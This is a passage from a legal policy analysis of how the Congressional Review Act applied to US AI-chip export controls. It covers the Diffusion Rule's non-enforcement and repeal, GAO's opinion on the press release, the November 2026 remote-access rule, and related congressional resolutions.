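The new Congress had opened on 3 January, so the ordinary review periods covered the rule and Republicans didn't need the lookback period. They controlled both chambers, and from 20 January they had a president who would sign a disapproval resolution. BIS presumably submitted the rule to Congress, since the Act prevents an unsubmitted rule from taking effect and GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) treats this one as legally in effect.

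Even so, Congress passed no resolution against the rule. None of the 22 resolutions listed in The Regulatory Review's *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* cancelled a rule on AI. Most dealt with energy, pollution, banking or federal land.

One likely reason is that the administration could remove the rule on its own. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) change export controls without first taking public comments, a power BIS cites in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). The slow repeal process that makes the Congressional Review Act so useful against other rules was therefore not much of an obstacle here.

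### Undoing a rule by press release

On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, Commerce announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported that Commerce also promised a formal repeal and, later, a replacement. The repeal and the replacement both took another 18 months.

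Non-enforcement is a tempting way to undo a rule because it works immediately and the agency doesn't have to draft a new regulation or defend one in court. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law in a particular case. A blanket policy of non-enforcement is easier to challenge.

But the rule remained law. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to penalize a breach of export controls. In principle, a later administration could therefore pursue companies for shipments they made during the pause. The companies could argue that they had relied on the announcement, but Pillsbury still advised exporters to keep checking transactions against the Diffusion Rule.

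The announcement also cast doubt on an older requirement. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to an office elsewhere. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different section of the export regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, companies asked whether the older requirement still applied, according to Holland & Knight (2026). On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement, BIS confirmed that it did (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). A formal repeal would probably have settled the question immediately, because BIS would have had to specify which text it was removing.

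### GAO's opinion on the press release

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO whether the repeal announced in the press release was a rule under the Act. GAO's opinion B-337935, issued on 12 May 2026, treated the planned repeal and the non-enforcement policy separately.

GAO found that the repeal was not yet ready for review. The press release had been unclear because the web version stated that Commerce had "announced" a repeal, while the PDF stated that it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the Diffusion Rule would stay on the books until the process was finished. GAO accepted this and knew of no further steps, but BIS had sent a final rule to the White House budget office in February, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026). That probably would not have changed GAO's answer, because an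 agency can still revise or drop a rule at that stage.

The non-enforcement policy, however, applied to every exporter from the day of the announcement and changed how the agency would use its powers, so it met the Act's definition of a rule.

Commerce argued that the policy was not a final action, citing a test that the federal appeals court in Washington uses to decide when someone can sue an agency. Under that test, the agency must have finished making its decision, and the decision must have legal consequences. GAO replied that the test applies to lawsuits and does not limit Congress's oversight. GAO also considered the policy final. In 2024 it had found that draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology was not a rule, because the institute was still collecting comments and planned to revise the draft. Commerce, by contrast, had not invited comments on its instruction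 to enforcement staff or presented it as provisional.

Two of the Act's three exceptions did not apply, because the policy named no company and was not about managing staff. The dispute was over the third, which covers agency procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders. Commerce argued that it had only explained how it would use its discretion, and cited two GAO opinions on immigration. One concerned a 2018 Justice Department memo on prosecuting everyone who crossed the border illegally, and the other concerned the end of a program that made some migrants wait in Mexico for their hearings. GAO had found that the exception applied in both cases because the migrants' legal rights had not changed.

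GAO considered the chip policy different because it suspended licensing and reporting duties for everyone the rule covered. A closer precedent was GAO's January 2026 opinion on the credit-union regulator, which had used a press statement to end a requirement to report income from overdraft fees. Commerce had also weakened its case by telling GAO that not enforcing the rule would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

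GAO's conclusion seems right, but the distinction is less clear than the opinion suggests. In 2024, GAO had found that the exception covered a 12-month break from penalties for student-loan borrowers who missed payments, since the payments were still due and the penalties would return. The Diffusion Rule also hadn't changed on paper. The main difference is that Commerce paused enforcement completely and set no end date. Commerce might therefore have avoided making a rule if it had announced a temporary grace period or a focus on the most serious violations.

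According to GAO, Commerce should have submitted the press release to Congress before the policy took effect. Pillsbury reported that it had not. Warren had GAO's opinion printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May, the customary way to start the Senate's review period. By September no resolution against the press release had reached a vote. Trump could have vetoed one, and even a successful resolution would have ended the blanket policy but left officials to decide whether to bring each case.

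### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This too is an interim final rule. It took effect on publication, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

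The rule removed the control on model weights and several licensing exceptions. It kept the worldwide reach of US controls over certain foreign-made chips and an exception for chip manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

It also added a license requirement for exporters who know that their chips will go to a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is roughly the combined power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the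 law firm Wiley. Chinese companies could therefore use chips they were unable to import by renting them abroad.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

### Analysis: what the Act means for the November rule

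No court has considered how the Act applies to this rule, but its text suggests some consequences. They depend partly on the fact that BIS, rather than Congress, ended the Diffusion Rule:

| | Non-enforcement | Repeal by BIS | Disapproval by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | Remains law | Ends on the date of repeal | Treated as never in effect |
| How BIS could restore it | Resume enforcement | Issue a new rule | Change it substantially, or wait for a new law |

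If Congress had cancelled the Diffusion Rule in 2025, the re-issue bar would have applied when BIS wrote the November rule. The Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing had covered all five countries that now face new license requirements. The new rule would probably have been different enough to avoid the bar under the Sixth Circuit panel's approach, which compares whole rules. But under Judge Griffin's approach, which compares provisions, a chip company could have argued that BIS was reissuing a requirement that Congress had cancelled. The company might have struggled to get a court to hear that argument, since export law exempts BIS from most ordinary review, but the bar would still have bound the agency.

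The administration kept more freedom for itself and its successors by not involving Congress. A future administration could, for example, restore the control on model weights word for word.

Congress could still cancel the November rule, but that might restore the earlier requirements, which could surprise the rule's opponents. In September 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency removed methane limits that it had set in 2016 for new oil and gas facilities. Congress cancelled that rollback, and Biden signed the resolution on 30 June 2021. The agency considered the 2016 limits back in force immediately, as if the rollback had never happened.

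By the same reasoning, cancelling the November rule would restore the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. It would also end the new controls on remote access and the five countries' licenses, because a resolution can't cancel only the repeal. The re-issue bar would make it harder for BIS to bring those controls back. If courts compared provisions, the bar could even stop BIS from repealing the Diffusion Rule a second time.

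So a member of Congress who wants strict chip controls has a difficult choice. If BIS had published the repeal separately, Congress could have voted on it without putting the new controls at risk. There is no sign that BIS combined them to protect the repeal, but any agency could protect an unpopular repeal by adding measures that the repeal's critics support. Warren's resolution against the withdrawal of a consumer-complaints rule, the U.S. Senate's *S.J. Res. 176* (2026), appears to present a simpler choice because it names only the withdrawal.

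The Congress that opens in January 2027 can review the November rule because BIS published it within the lookback period. But Trump can veto a resolution, and by the time his successor takes office in 2029, the rule will be too old for the fast-track procedure. BIS may issue a final version after it considers the comments, and that would be a new rule with its own review period. If BIS waited until late 2028 to issue it, the next Congress and president could cancel it, but under the methane precedent that might restore the interim rule.

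### A resolution against a suspension

Democrats have already used the Act to challenge a relaxation of export controls. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on certain listed foreign companies to businesses at least half owned by those companies. Without the extension, a listed company could keep buying through a subsidiary. Six weeks later, after a trade truce with China, BIS suspended the extension for a year in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025).

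Warren and ten other Democrats introduced a resolution against the suspension on 5 March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *S.J. Res. 112* (2026) records that senators removed it from committee by petition on 30 April. It was then eligible for a vote, but as of June the Senate had taken no further action since placing it on its calendar, according to wtfvote.us' *119-sjres112*. The Senate's 60 session days have almost certainly run out since then.

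BIS has meanwhile extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 through a separate rule, which the resolution does not name. The new Congress could review the extension, but the new review period will not start until after the extension is due to end. An agency that relaxes a control through a series of short suspensions could therefore have each one end before Congress can overturn it, at least until a resolution passes and the re-issue bar applies to the next suspension.

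### Individual licenses and outbound investment

Many important decisions about chip exports are not rules. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule that let it consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Congress could review that rule, but a license for one exporter would normally fall outside the Act.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 2 that month, would fill this gap. Commerce would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing such a sale, and Congress could block the sale by joint resolution. Khawam (2026) notes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that a determined president could veto the resolution. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales since the 1970s, and none of the roughly 300 resolutions introduced has stopped a sale. The bill's ban on selling the most advanced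 chips to China would be stronger because it would not depend on a new vote for each sale.

Congress has already written one AI-related program into law. In November 2024 the Treasury issued a rule that banned some American investments in Chinese companies developing advanced chips, quantum technology or certain AI systems, and required investors to report others. The rule was based on a Biden executive order and was issued about three months after the lookback cutoff, so Republicans could easily have cancelled it in 2025.

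Instead, Congress put the program into statute that December in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defense law. The act added technologies such as hypersonic weapons and gave the Treasury 450 days to write new regulations. Congress can still cancel those regulations, but the Treasury would still be legally required to replace them, and section 803 of the Congressional Review Act would give it another year to do so. A future administration could decline to enforce the program, as this one did with the Diffusion Rule, but to abolish it Congress would have to pass another law, which a minority of senators could filibuster.
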